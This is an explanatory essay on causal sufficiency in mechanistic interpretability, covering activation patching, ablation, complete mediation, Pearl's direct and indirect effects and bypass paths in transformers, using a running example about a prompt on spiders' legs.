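# Causal sufficiency of intermediate concepts: when known internal variables account for a model's computation

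## Internal variables, interventions and a running example

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. Researchers often describe this computation as a short chain of named steps. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model continues with "8". A natural explanation is that the model first computes that the animal is a spider, and then produces the number of legs that spiders have. In this explanation, "spider" is an intermediate concept, which is a quantity the model computes between input and output and whose meaning people can state. Intermediate concepts are causally sufficient for an answer when all of the computation relevant to it passes through them and no unmeasured common cause contributes to the observed effects.

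The prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the evidence for that step must come from inside the model. Finding it requires some vocabulary from causal modelling and a rough picture of how a language model is built.

### A network as a causal graph

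A neural network computes its output through a series of arithmetic steps, each of which takes numbers from earlier steps and produces a new one. This computation can be drawn as a causal graph, with a node for every number and an arrow for every dependence. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines A as a parent of B, with an arrow from A to B, if changing A alone changes B for some setting of all the other variables. In an ordinary network the arrows never form a loop, so the input determines every other value. The nodes between input and output are the internal variables. Researchers can choose how much of the network each variable covers, from a single neuron (one number) to the output of a whole layer.

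Scientists who study economies or the weather have to infer causal graphs from data, but a neural network's code specifies its graph, and anyone who runs the network can record or overwrite any value in it exactly. The Stanford AI Lab, in a post on explanation methods, calls it something of a paradox that complete knowledge of these low-level causes doesn't answer the questions people ask. We still lack a much smaller graph, in human terms, that is faithful to the full one.

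The post illustrates this with a network that correctly adds three numbers using a hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in L3, and then adds the third. This hypothesis is a small causal graph meant to describe the network's actual one. It could be wrong even if the network always gives the right sum, because there are many ways to add three numbers.

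### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. At each position the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. This list of numbers can have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It starts out encoding little more than the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it in turn.

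A standard layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions (in these models, earlier ones), and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts take the residual stream as their input, and both add their output back to it instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum. In simplified notation, for one position:

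$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $k$. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position (the word "is" in the spider prompt) into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model answers "8" when "8" has the highest score.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the architecture does not force the answer to pass through an intermediate concept. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. So if a middle layer computes "spider" from "spins webs", traces of "webs" can remain in the same vector as "spider", and later layers can use either. Attention can also carry the traces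 of "webs" to the final position separately.

### Concepts as directions

The concept "spider" is usually spread across several entries of the vector. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in activation space, the space of all values the vector can take. A direction defines a weighted sum of the entries, and the size of that sum is the strength of the concept.

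Geiger and colleagues give an example with two neurons. A 20-degree rotation maps two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, to the neurons' values, $n_1$ and $n_2$. Each value depends on both inputs, so neither neuron corresponds to a single input. The inputs lie along axes tilted away from the neurons, and weighted sums of the neurons' values recover them. The sum $0.94\,n_1 - 0.34\,n_2$ gives $x_1$, up to rounding, and another sum gives $x_2$.

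The idea that networks represent concepts in this way is called the "linear representation hypothesis". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include language models that represent the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version has plenty of support, but evidence from one concept, layer or model does not automatically extend to another.

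A direction that steers a model's behaviour may be only part of how the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Similarly, any "spider direction" would be a candidate for the variable in the explanation, but the model might hold other information about spiders elsewhere.

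### Reading a variable and intervening on it

The simplest way to study an internal variable is to read it with a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activations. If a probe can distinguish spider prompts from ant prompts at layer 20, then layer 20 contains information that separates them.

A probe's results depend on which variable it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones in the model's activations with an accuracy of only 62 to 75 per cent. When researchers instead trained the probes to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The activations did encode the board, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than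 their colour.

A probe can accurately recover information that the network doesn't use. Suppose that L2 in the adding network contained the sum of the first two numbers, but the connection from L2 to the output had weight zero. A probe on L2 would recover the sum perfectly, even though the sum in L2 had no effect on the output. This is why Barez and colleagues say that probing in general gives no causal evidence, though it is useful for finding places to investigate.

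Causal evidence comes from intervention: set an internal variable to a chosen value during a run, and let the rest of the computation proceed. In the graph, the variable's usual formula gives way to a constant, so the variable stops responding to its parents while everything downstream responds to the new value. When the variable is the strength of a concept along a direction $v$ of length 1, the current reading is $v \cdot h$, and the intervention that sets it to $c$ is

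$$h' = h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v$$

This moves the vector along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ as it was.

In the adding network, such a test can check whether L3 holds the sum of the first two inputs. For the input 1, 3, 5, this partial sum is 4 and the network outputs 9. For the input 4, 5, 6, the partial sum is 9. If L3 holds the partial sum, replacing its value in the first run with its value from the second should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 would be one piece of evidence for the hypothesis, but establishing it requires the predicted and actual outputs to match for all inputs.

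The direction that best detects a concept may also differ from the one that best changes it. A theoretical result unifies the two directions under a suitable choice of geometry, but Lee and colleagues note that it covers only the last layer before the output. The model would use a concept like "spider" well before that layer.

### Patching in both directions, and ablation

The test on the adding network is an example of patching, an intervention that replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another input. Geiger and colleagues use "interchange intervention" as a synonym for patching.

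Patching needs a pair of prompts. For the spider prompt, a suitable partner is "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", where the right answer is "6". Call the run on the original prompt the normal run and the run on the honey prompt the altered run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two procedures:

- **Normal into altered** ("denoising"). Save the variable's value from the spider run, insert it into the honey run, and see whether the answer moves from "6" to "8". This tests whether the variable is enough to restore the normal answer.
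- **Altered into normal** ("noising"). Save the value from the honey run, insert it into the spider run, and see whether the answer "8" breaks down. This tests whether the normal answer needs the variable to keep its normal value.

Restoring a variable in the altered run and disturbing it in the normal run can give different results. Suppose the answer requires both A and B to have their normal values. Restoring A alone in the altered run does not bring back the answer, because B is still wrong, but disturbing A alone in the normal run changes the answer. If either variable is enough by itself, restoring A in the altered run brings back the answer, and disturbing A in the normal run has no effect on it, because B still has its normal value.

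Being sufficient to restore the answer is a weaker property than causal sufficiency. With two interchangeable variables, A can restore the answer even though B offers a second route to it. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, follows common usage and lists the first procedure as a measure of "sufficiency" and the second as a measure of "necessity", so "sufficiency" there means only the weaker property.

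A patching experiment can only find variables whose values differ between the original and altered prompts, so the results depend on how the prompt is altered. Swapping "spins webs" for "makes honey" changes the animal but keeps the question the same, so patching finds variables that differ between the two animals. Swapping "legs" for "wings" would instead find variables related to the question. Neither swap would reveal the variables that encode that the text is English or that a number should come next, because these are the same in both runs.

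Ablation is less precise than patching. It removes a variable's contribution by overwriting it with a value that carries no information about the particular input. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the variable's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most internal variables and a model may never produce it in normal operation. They generally prefer patching to both. If an ablation spoils the answer "8", the variable mattered, but we can't tell from this alone whether it carried information about the animal, the question or something as general as the language of the prompt.

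### Two hypotheses about the spider prompt

With these tools it is possible to write the explanation of the spider prompt as a causal graph. The simplest version is a chain:

prompt → spider → 8

The rival keeps the chain and adds an arrow that goes around the concept:

prompt → spider → 8, and also prompt → 8

The extra arrow is plausible because text about webs and legs often contains the number eight. A model could have learned that association directly, so that "spins webs" and "legs" together raise the score of "8" whether or not anything in the model represents a spider. Both graphs predict the same answer, and both allow a probe to find "spider" in the middle layers. Both can also predict that changing "spider" to another animal will change the answer, as it did when researchers tried it on this prompt, because the concept still affects the answer in the graph with the extra arrow.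 The graphs differ in how much of the answer depends on the concept.

In this chain, the answer "8" depends on the question as well as on "spider", since a question about wings would have a different answer. For a fair test, the hypothesis must therefore be restricted to prompts that ask for a number of legs and vary only in how they describe the animal. The behaviour is the score the model gives to "8" relative to other numbers, and the interventions are changes to the model's "spider" variable, such as patching in its value from the honey prompt. Changing the inputs, the behaviour or the interventions changes the claim being tested, and may change whether it holds.

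### A toy network

Real transformers have far too many variables to work through by hand, so it helps to have a network small enough to hold in one's head. This one has four variables and four arrows. The input X feeds two internal variables, Z and U, and both of these feed the output Y:

$$Z = f(X), \qquad U = g(X), \qquad Y = k(Z, U)$$

Z is the variable the researcher has found and named. U is everything else the network computes from X that might affect Y, which nobody has looked for or named. There is no arrow between Z and U or directly from X to Y, so X can influence Y by only two routes, one through Z and one through U.

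In the running example, X is the description of the animal, Z is "spider", and Y is the score for "8". U is whatever the model extracts from "spins webs" without going through Z. The toy network behaves like the simple chain if U has no effect on Y, and like the rival if it does.

A researcher who only records Z and Y will have trouble telling these cases apart. X drives both Z and U, so the two tend to change together across prompts, and Z can predict Y very well even when much of X's effect on Y passes through U. Setting Z by hand shows that Z has some effect on Y, but not whether Z accounts for Y.

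## What causal sufficiency means for a set of internal variables

The term "causal sufficiency" comes from work on inferring causes from statistical data, where it means that no common cause is missing from the variables under study. An explanation such as prompt → spider → 8 requires this, and also requires that the named variables carry all of the input's effect on the answer.

### The classical condition

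Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, define a set of variables as causally sufficient for a population if every common cause of two or more variables in the set is either in the set or has the same value for every member of the population. A common cause of two variables affects each by some route that doesn't pass through the other. We can call this condition "classical causal sufficiency" to distinguish it from the stronger condition that explanations of neural networks require.

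One of their examples is a sample of lead and copper pennies. Among pennies of the same metal, density and electrical conductivity are independent. In the mixed sample they are correlated, because the metal affects both. So the set {density, conductivity} is not classically sufficient for the mixed sample. Adding the metal to the set would make it sufficient, and so would removing the copper pennies, since the metal would then be the same for every coin.

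Causal discovery methods, which infer causal graphs from data, need causal sufficiency because they rely on the causal Markov condition. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, states the Markov condition for sets of variables that omit no common cause. Under this condition, once we know a variable's immediate causes, only its effects can tell us anything more about it. For example, a child who is exposed to chicken pox may catch the virus and develop a rash. Once we know that the child is infected, knowing about the exposure tells us nothing more about the rash.

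Discovery methods apply this reasoning in reverse. If exposure and rash become independent once infection is known, they infer that no direct arrow connects the two. This inference goes wrong when a common cause is missing from the data. If nobody recorded the metal, density and conductivity stay correlated whatever else the researcher controls for, and a method that assumes classical sufficiency will draw an arrow between them even though neither affects the other.

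*Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) proposes a weaker condition called interventional sufficiency. A set of variables meets it if some causal model over just those variables correctly predicts both observations and the effects of interventions. Suppose a hidden variable W takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. Variable A depends on whether W is at least 2, and variable B depends on A and on whether W is odd. The set {A, B} is not classically sufficient, because W is a common cause of A and B. But whether W is at least 2 is independent of whether it is odd. The set is therefore interventionally sufficient, since a model with a single arrow from A to B and independent noise for each variable predicts everything correctly.

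### Why neither condition excludes a bypass path

Recall the two routes in the toy network, where nobody has measured U:

X → Z → Y, and also X → U → Y

Suppose the researcher has the set {X, Z, Y}, which leaves out U. U affects Y but not X or Z, so it isn't a common cause of any two variables in the set. The set is therefore classically sufficient, no matter how much of X's effect on Y passes through U.

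The set is also interventionally sufficient. Substituting U = g(X) gives Y = k(Z, g(X)), a correct model with a direct arrow from X to Y. Peters and colleagues note that, in general, leaving out an intermediate variable preserves interventional sufficiency. Even the set {X, Y}, which contains no internal variables, is sufficient in both senses.

The classical condition does exclude the bypass if we leave out the input X. The set {Z, Y} fails the condition because X affects both Z and, through U, Y, which makes it a hidden common cause. But interpretability researchers choose the input, so X is nearly always in their set. The route through U then counts as a bypass path instead of part of a hidden common cause, and they need a further condition to exclude it.

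### Complete mediation

That further condition is complete mediation, which means that changing the input no longer changes the output once the chosen variables are fixed. To state it exactly, let $Z(x)$ and $Y(x)$ be the values of Z and Y on input $x$, and let $Y(x, z)$ be the output on input $x$ when an intervention sets Z to $z$. In the toy network, $Y(x, z) = k(z, g(x))$.

The strong form says that for every value $z$ and every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

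$$Y(x, z) = Y(x', z)$$

The weak form only uses values of Z that come from real inputs:

$$Y(x, Z(x')) = Y(x')$$

In the running example, $x$ could be the spider prompt and $x'$ the honey prompt. Under the weak form, if we run the model on the spider prompt and patch in the "animal" variable from the honey prompt, we get exactly the output the honey prompt would have given.

The strong form implies the weak one. By the strong form, $Y(x, Z(x'))$ equals $Y(x', Z(x'))$, and this equals $Y(x')$ because setting Z to the value it already has changes nothing. In the other direction, if the weak form holds for every pair of inputs, then the strong form holds for every $z$ that some input produces. It may still fail for other values. Suppose X is 0 or 1, Z and U are both copies of X, and

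$$Y = Z + U \cdot Z(Z - 1)$$

The second term is zero when Z is 0 or 1, so patching never reveals U's effect on Y. If we set Z to 2, a value it never takes in normal operation, then Y = 2 + 2U and we can see the bypass.

Testing the weak form on a single pair of prompts shows even less. Suppose the spider model has a bypass that responds only to the word "webs". The animal variable would pass perfectly in a comparison of "makes honey" with "barks", because the bypass is inactive on both prompts. Comparing either prompt with "spins webs" would reveal the bypass.

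### Mediation as a three-variable chain

Complete mediation is a special case of causal abstraction, the theory of when a small causal graph faithfully summarises a large one. Call the network $L$ and the small graph $H$. An abstraction needs two translations: $\tau$ turns a full state of the network into values for the variables of $H$, and $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on $H$. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

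$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the small graph.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't specify where in the network each high-level variable is. A constructive abstraction specifies the location by giving each high-level variable its own block of low-level variables, with no overlap between blocks, and a map from the block's values to the variable's value.

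Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to get $B_1$, compares the other two to get $B_2$, and then checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. In their small, hand-built network, two neurons compute the positive parts of $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. Both are zero if the first two objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. These two neurons form the block for $B_1$, and the map computes $B_1$ by checking whether their values are equal.

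For mediation, the small graph has three variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues merge all of the network's inputs into X, the chosen internal variables into Z and the outputs into Y, and remove everything else by substituting its formulas into the formulas that use it. The result either has an arrow from X to Y or is a simple chain:

X → Z → Y

According to the journal version of their work, having the chain is equivalent to complete mediation. In an earlier version, Geiger and colleagues claim only that if the graph is a chain, then Z completely mediates the effect of changing from a given input $x$ to a given input $x'$. The converse needs more because a missing arrow requires the strong form, in which Y ignores X at every setting of Z. Patching results establish this only if the weak form holds for all pairs of inputs and Z ranges only over values that inputs produce. Otherwise the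 network with $Y = Z + U \cdot Z(Z-1)$ would be a counterexample.

For the purposes of interpretability, a set of internal variables is causally sufficient when both the variables completely mediate the behaviour and no common cause is missing from the set made up of the input, those variables and the output.

The second condition still matters when the chosen set has several members. Suppose a model computes an unmeasured variable, "spider", and derives from it two measured ones, "is an arachnid" and "lives in a web", which together determine the answer. The measured variables completely mediate the effect of the prompt, but they share a hidden common cause. Merging them into one variable removes the problem for claims about their joint effect, but it doesn't help someone infer how one affects the other from how they vary together across prompts.

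### Why a whole layer is sufficient, and why that is uninformative

It is easy to find internal variables that meet the definition. In a standard network, each layer is a function of the whole layer before it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

If we fix the entire state of layer 20, at every position in the text, we also fix everything computed after it, so changing the prompt can no longer change the output. The complete layer, treated as one variable, is therefore causally sufficient for every behaviour on every input. This follows from the architecture alone and is equally true of a network with random weights, so it gives no information about what a particular model has learned.

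A single position is usually not sufficient. If we fix the residual stream at the final position after layer 20, attention in layer 21 can still bring in information from the position of "webs". The final position carries everything that matters for the next token only after the last attention step.

A sufficient variable can also be small and still be uninteresting. The final score for "8" is a single number, and it trivially mediates its own value. The explanation prompt → spider → 8 is informative because it involves a small set of specific variables, their meaning differs from the answer, and it implies that the rest of the network's state can be ignored, which could easily be false.

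### Sufficient for what?

Whether a set of variables is causally sufficient depends on the behaviour, the inputs and the interventions.

Take the behaviour first. Suppose Z and U are both +1 on the spider prompt and −1 on the honey prompt, and the model's preference for "8" over "6" is

$$S = 3Z + U$$

The network answers "8" when $S$ is positive. Normally $S$ is 4 for the spider prompt and −4 for the honey prompt. If we patch Z from the spider run into the honey run, $S$ becomes 3 − 1 = 2, and the answer changes to "8". The sign of $S$ always matches the sign of Z, so Z completely mediates which answer the network gives. It doesn't completely mediate the score $S$, since the patched score is 2 and complete mediation requires 4.

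A bypass shows up only if something makes it vary, so the choice of inputs matters. The spider explanation covers only prompts that ask about legs, because information about the question may take another route. Spirtes and colleagues note that without some restriction on circumstances, nearly every variable would count as a cause of nearly every other. For example, a dictator could arrange for the number of births in Chicago to depend on the price of tea in China. Similarly, a bizarre string of text could probably make almost any part of a language model affect the answer, so a useful claim has to specify a range of prompts.

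Patching tests only values that Z takes on real inputs, while setting Z by hand can test others. Patching is arguably the fairer test of a claim about how the model normally works. Someone who plans to steer the model with unusually large values of Z needs the strong form to hold for those values too.

The same choices arise when sufficiency is a matter of degree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a measure of how similar the two models' states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarity scores. They add that, for safety reasons, people may need an interpretation to be perfectly faithful on some inputs while tolerating errors on others.

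### Four weaker properties

Several other properties are easy to mistake for causal sufficiency. The toy network can separate them. Let X be 0 or 1, and let Z and U both be copies of X. Here are five possible formulas for the output:

| Formula | Y when X = 0, with Z set to 1 | Y when X = 1, with Z set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = Z | 1 | 0 |
| Y = U | 0 | 1 |
| Y = (Z + U)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y = max(Z, U) | 1 | 1 |
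| Y = min(Z, U) | 0 | 0 |

In normal operation, Y equals X in all five networks. Complete mediation requires the results 1 and 0, which only the first network gives.

**Decodability.** In the network with Y = U, a probe on Z recovers X perfectly, but the network doesn't use Z. The adding network could likewise ignore a sum stored in L2. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly hold that part of a system represents something only if it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent. Decoding provides evidence only for the first condition.

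**Predictive completeness.** *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures how well a set of concepts accounts for a model's predictions. It treats the scores of a complete set as "sufficient statistics" for the prediction, meaning that once we know the scores, nothing else about the input helps predict the output. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) continues this work. Complete mediation implies predictive completeness on the same inputs, because the output is then a function of Z, but the converse is false. In the network with Y = (Z + U)/2, Z predicts the output perfectly, but patching Z moves the output only half as far as complete mediation requires.

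**Being enough to change the output.** In Y = max(Z, U), where Z and U are interchangeable, Z can turn the output on but not off. The same network shows a limit of sub-circuit analysis, in which researchers look for a minimal set of connections that preserves a behaviour after they ablate the rest. If we ablate U by setting it to 0, the output still equals X on every input. The route through Z is therefore "sufficient" in that sense, even though U also carries the effect in the intact network.

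**Necessity.** When Y = min(Z, U), the output needs both variables, so Z alone can turn it off but not on. A researcher who only tried to turn the output off would find that Z matters but might miss U. This fits the remark by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues that ablation studies test whether a model uses a concept but do not characterise how.

Patching in both directions distinguishes the first network from the other four. In a real model, each patch would have to reproduce the other prompt's full output, for every pair of prompts the claim covers.

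### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

All of this assumes we know which internal variable Z is. Concepts are usually spread across many neurons, so researchers have to search for a map from activations to concepts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue that if this map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm will fit almost any network.

Distributed alignment search learns a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable in a proposed algorithm. To intervene, researchers convert the activations, replace the chosen coordinates with their values from another input, and convert back. Training adjusts the function to make the network's outputs under these interventions match the algorithm's. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions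 on which the two outputs match.

In the original version of the method the function is a rotation, which restricts concepts to linear directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, for interventions whose values come from real inputs, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
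2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this is possible. If the activations identify the input, a complex enough map can compute the value of any concept from them, even if the network never does. And if some activations produce each possible output, the map can send every patched combination to activations that give the output the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the resulting activations into an output.

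The experiments go further than the theorem, because the maps also work on networks that can't do the task. On hierarchical equality, non-linear maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy with randomly initialised networks. Sutter and colleagues also tested four sizes of Pythia language model on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps still aligned all four with an algorithm for it, and the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size.

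This is a version of an old problem in philosophy. Putnam and Searle argued that if implementing a computation only takes some mapping between the system's states and the computation's states, then nearly everything implements nearly every computation. A common response was to require the mapping to respect cause and effect. The theorem shows that even a causal requirement can be trivially met if the mapping has few enough constraints.

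One reply is to restrict the maps allowed between the network and the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of admissible maps, so anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm must also state which maps are allowed. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, no grouping of neurons revealed the algorithm, but rotating the activations did.

They also show that freer translations can make the interventions odd. For example, a circuit might store whether the first pair matches ($D_1$) and the final answer ($D_2$), but not whether the second pair matches. A translation can recover the missing comparison, because the second pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. But setting the first comparison while leaving the second alone then requires rewriting the formula for $D_2$ as well as overwriting a stored number. It is debatable whether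 such a circuit follows the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further, using only linear ones and limiting how much they can stretch a vector. The general theorem doesn't apply under such restrictions, but they don't determine a single correct map, and they need their own justification. A linear search may miss a concept that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

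The other main reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. It might not be possible to learn that map from limited data, and the map might not work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. This result only partly supports the reply, because the non-linear maps in their main experiments did generalise to held-out examples, so an ordinary train-test split would not have exposed the problem.

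For the spider explanation, this means "Z" must refer to a specific variable, and researchers must fix the map from activations to that variable before the final test. A single direction learned from some animals and tested on others would be much more convincing than a deep network trained to make the patches work. Researchers could also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model. If "spider" seems to mediate the answer there too, the evidence is coming from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

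## Computation that bypasses the measured variables

Once researchers have found a variable for "spider" and a way to set it, they can measure how much of the prompt's effect on the answer passes through the variable and how much bypasses it. The standard tools come from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for treatments that work in more than one way. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease, so the drug can have both a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

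### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl defines four effects, each comparing an original input $x$ with a new input $x'$. As before, $Y(x, z)$ is the output on input $x$ with Z set to $z$, and $Z(x)$ is Z's normal value on $x$. The last column gives each effect's size in a version of the toy network where Z and U are both copies of X, Y = 3Z + U, and X changes from 0 to 1.

| Effect | Definition | Toy network |
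|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(x') - Y(x)$ | 4 |
| Natural indirect | $Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x)$ | 3 |
| Natural direct | $Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x)$ | 1 |
| Controlled direct, at $z$ | $Y(x', z) - Y(x, z)$ | 1 |

In normal operation, changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 4. To find the indirect effect, we leave X at 0 and set Z to 1, the value it would take if X were 1. This gives Y = 3. To find the direct effect, we change X to 1 but clamp Z, holding it at its original value of 0. Only U changes, so Y = 1. Z therefore carries 3 of the 4 units, or 75 per cent of the effect, and the bypass path through U carries the other 25 per cent.

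The percentages are this easy to assign only because the network is linear, which means that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total and that the controlled direct effect is the same for every value of Z. Neither has to be true in a non-linear system.

To measure the natural direct effect, researchers change the input while holding Z at the value it had on the original input. For the controlled direct effect, they hold Z at a value they choose. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving this patient the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the patient is kept on aspirin throughout, because the drug then works.

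These definitions match the two forms of complete mediation. The strong form requires the controlled direct effect to be zero for every pair of inputs at every value of Z. The weak form requires the natural direct effect to be zero for every pair of inputs, in both directions. For Pearl's patient, the natural direct effect is zero when going from untreated to treated, but not when going from treated to untreated, because the patient loses the benefit of the drug while still taking the aspirin.

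According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992, before it had that name, and called it the "pure direct effect". It is hard to measure in people because each treated patient must be given the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without treatment. Researchers can't observe that amount in a trial with separate treated and untreated groups. With a neural network, they can run both inputs and copy the value from one run into the other.

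### From drug trials to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, describe their study as a first attempt to use mediation analysis to interpret language models. They studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. In one example, given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in this ratio, was about 93.

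They split this effect by using internal variables as mediators. They measured the direct effect by running the "man" prompt with a mediator held at its value from the "nurse" prompt, and the indirect effect by running the "nurse" prompt with the mediator set to its value from the "man" prompt.

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each select which positions to read from. In sentences about two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, they changed a pronoun from "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on just 10 of the 144 heads produced as large an indirect effect as intervening on all of them. Those 10 heads are not the whole mechanism, however, because part of the total effect remained even after accounting for every head. They suggest that the vector for "he" might itself favour some continuations over others, whatever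 occupation came earlier in the sentence.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of causal interpretability, credits this study with popularising the approach and describes the indirect effect as one of the most common measures of a variable's importance. Researchers often use a looser version of this measure that covers ablation as well as patching.

The indirect effect alone can't reveal a bypass. An indirect effect of 3 accounts for all of the computation if the total effect is 3, but only a tenth of it if the total is 30. Mueller and colleagues, for example, ask whether a model refuses a request because of a concept of toxicity or because of superficial correlates, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. Both could contribute, and a sizeable indirect effect through toxicity wouldn't show how much the correlates contribute.

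### Why networks have bypass paths

Residual connections let information take many routes through a model. At each position, information can pass through or skip each layer's attention, then pass through or skip its MLP. A model with 20 layers therefore has 2⁴⁰ routes at a single position, or about a trillion. Most of them may carry nothing relevant to a given answer, but the architecture doesn't rule any of them out.

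Attention adds routes between positions, so a researcher may replace a concept at one position while the answer is already available at another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, took steps to rule this out. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, each linking two entities by a relation. Some questions required two facts. Given an entity and two relations, the model had to find an intermediate entity, the bridge entity, and then the answer. The bridge entity appeared at the position of the first relation, after layer 5.

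Zhang and colleagues replaced this representation with one of the same bridge entity, taken from a different fact, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The model might already have stored the answer at the position of the second relation, which would let it answer correctly without using the patched representation. They therefore also replaced the representation at that position with one from a question with a different answer. After that, the model could get the original answer only by using the patched bridge entity.

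Early in training, when the model was memorising its training questions, it rarely passed this test. It passed more often later, as its accuracy on new combinations of facts also rose. So a model can answer a two-step question correctly before it has a reusable representation of the intermediate step, and how it computes the answer can change during training.

The third source of bypass paths is the training data, from which a model can learn direct associations, such as one linking webs and legs to the number eight. This requires no special architecture, and it can happen even if the model has also learned that spiders spin webs and have eight legs.

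### Shortcuts in two-step questions

The spider prompt is a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name.

They tested each hop separately. They first checked whether describing Stevie Wonder indirectly increased the model's internal recall of him, then whether increasing this recall helped the model use what it knew about his mother. They found the two-step pathway in more than 80 per cent of prompts for some types of relation. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop, and it grew stronger with model size only for that hop. A model could therefore represent the bridge entity clearly even when its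 answer depended only weakly on that representation.

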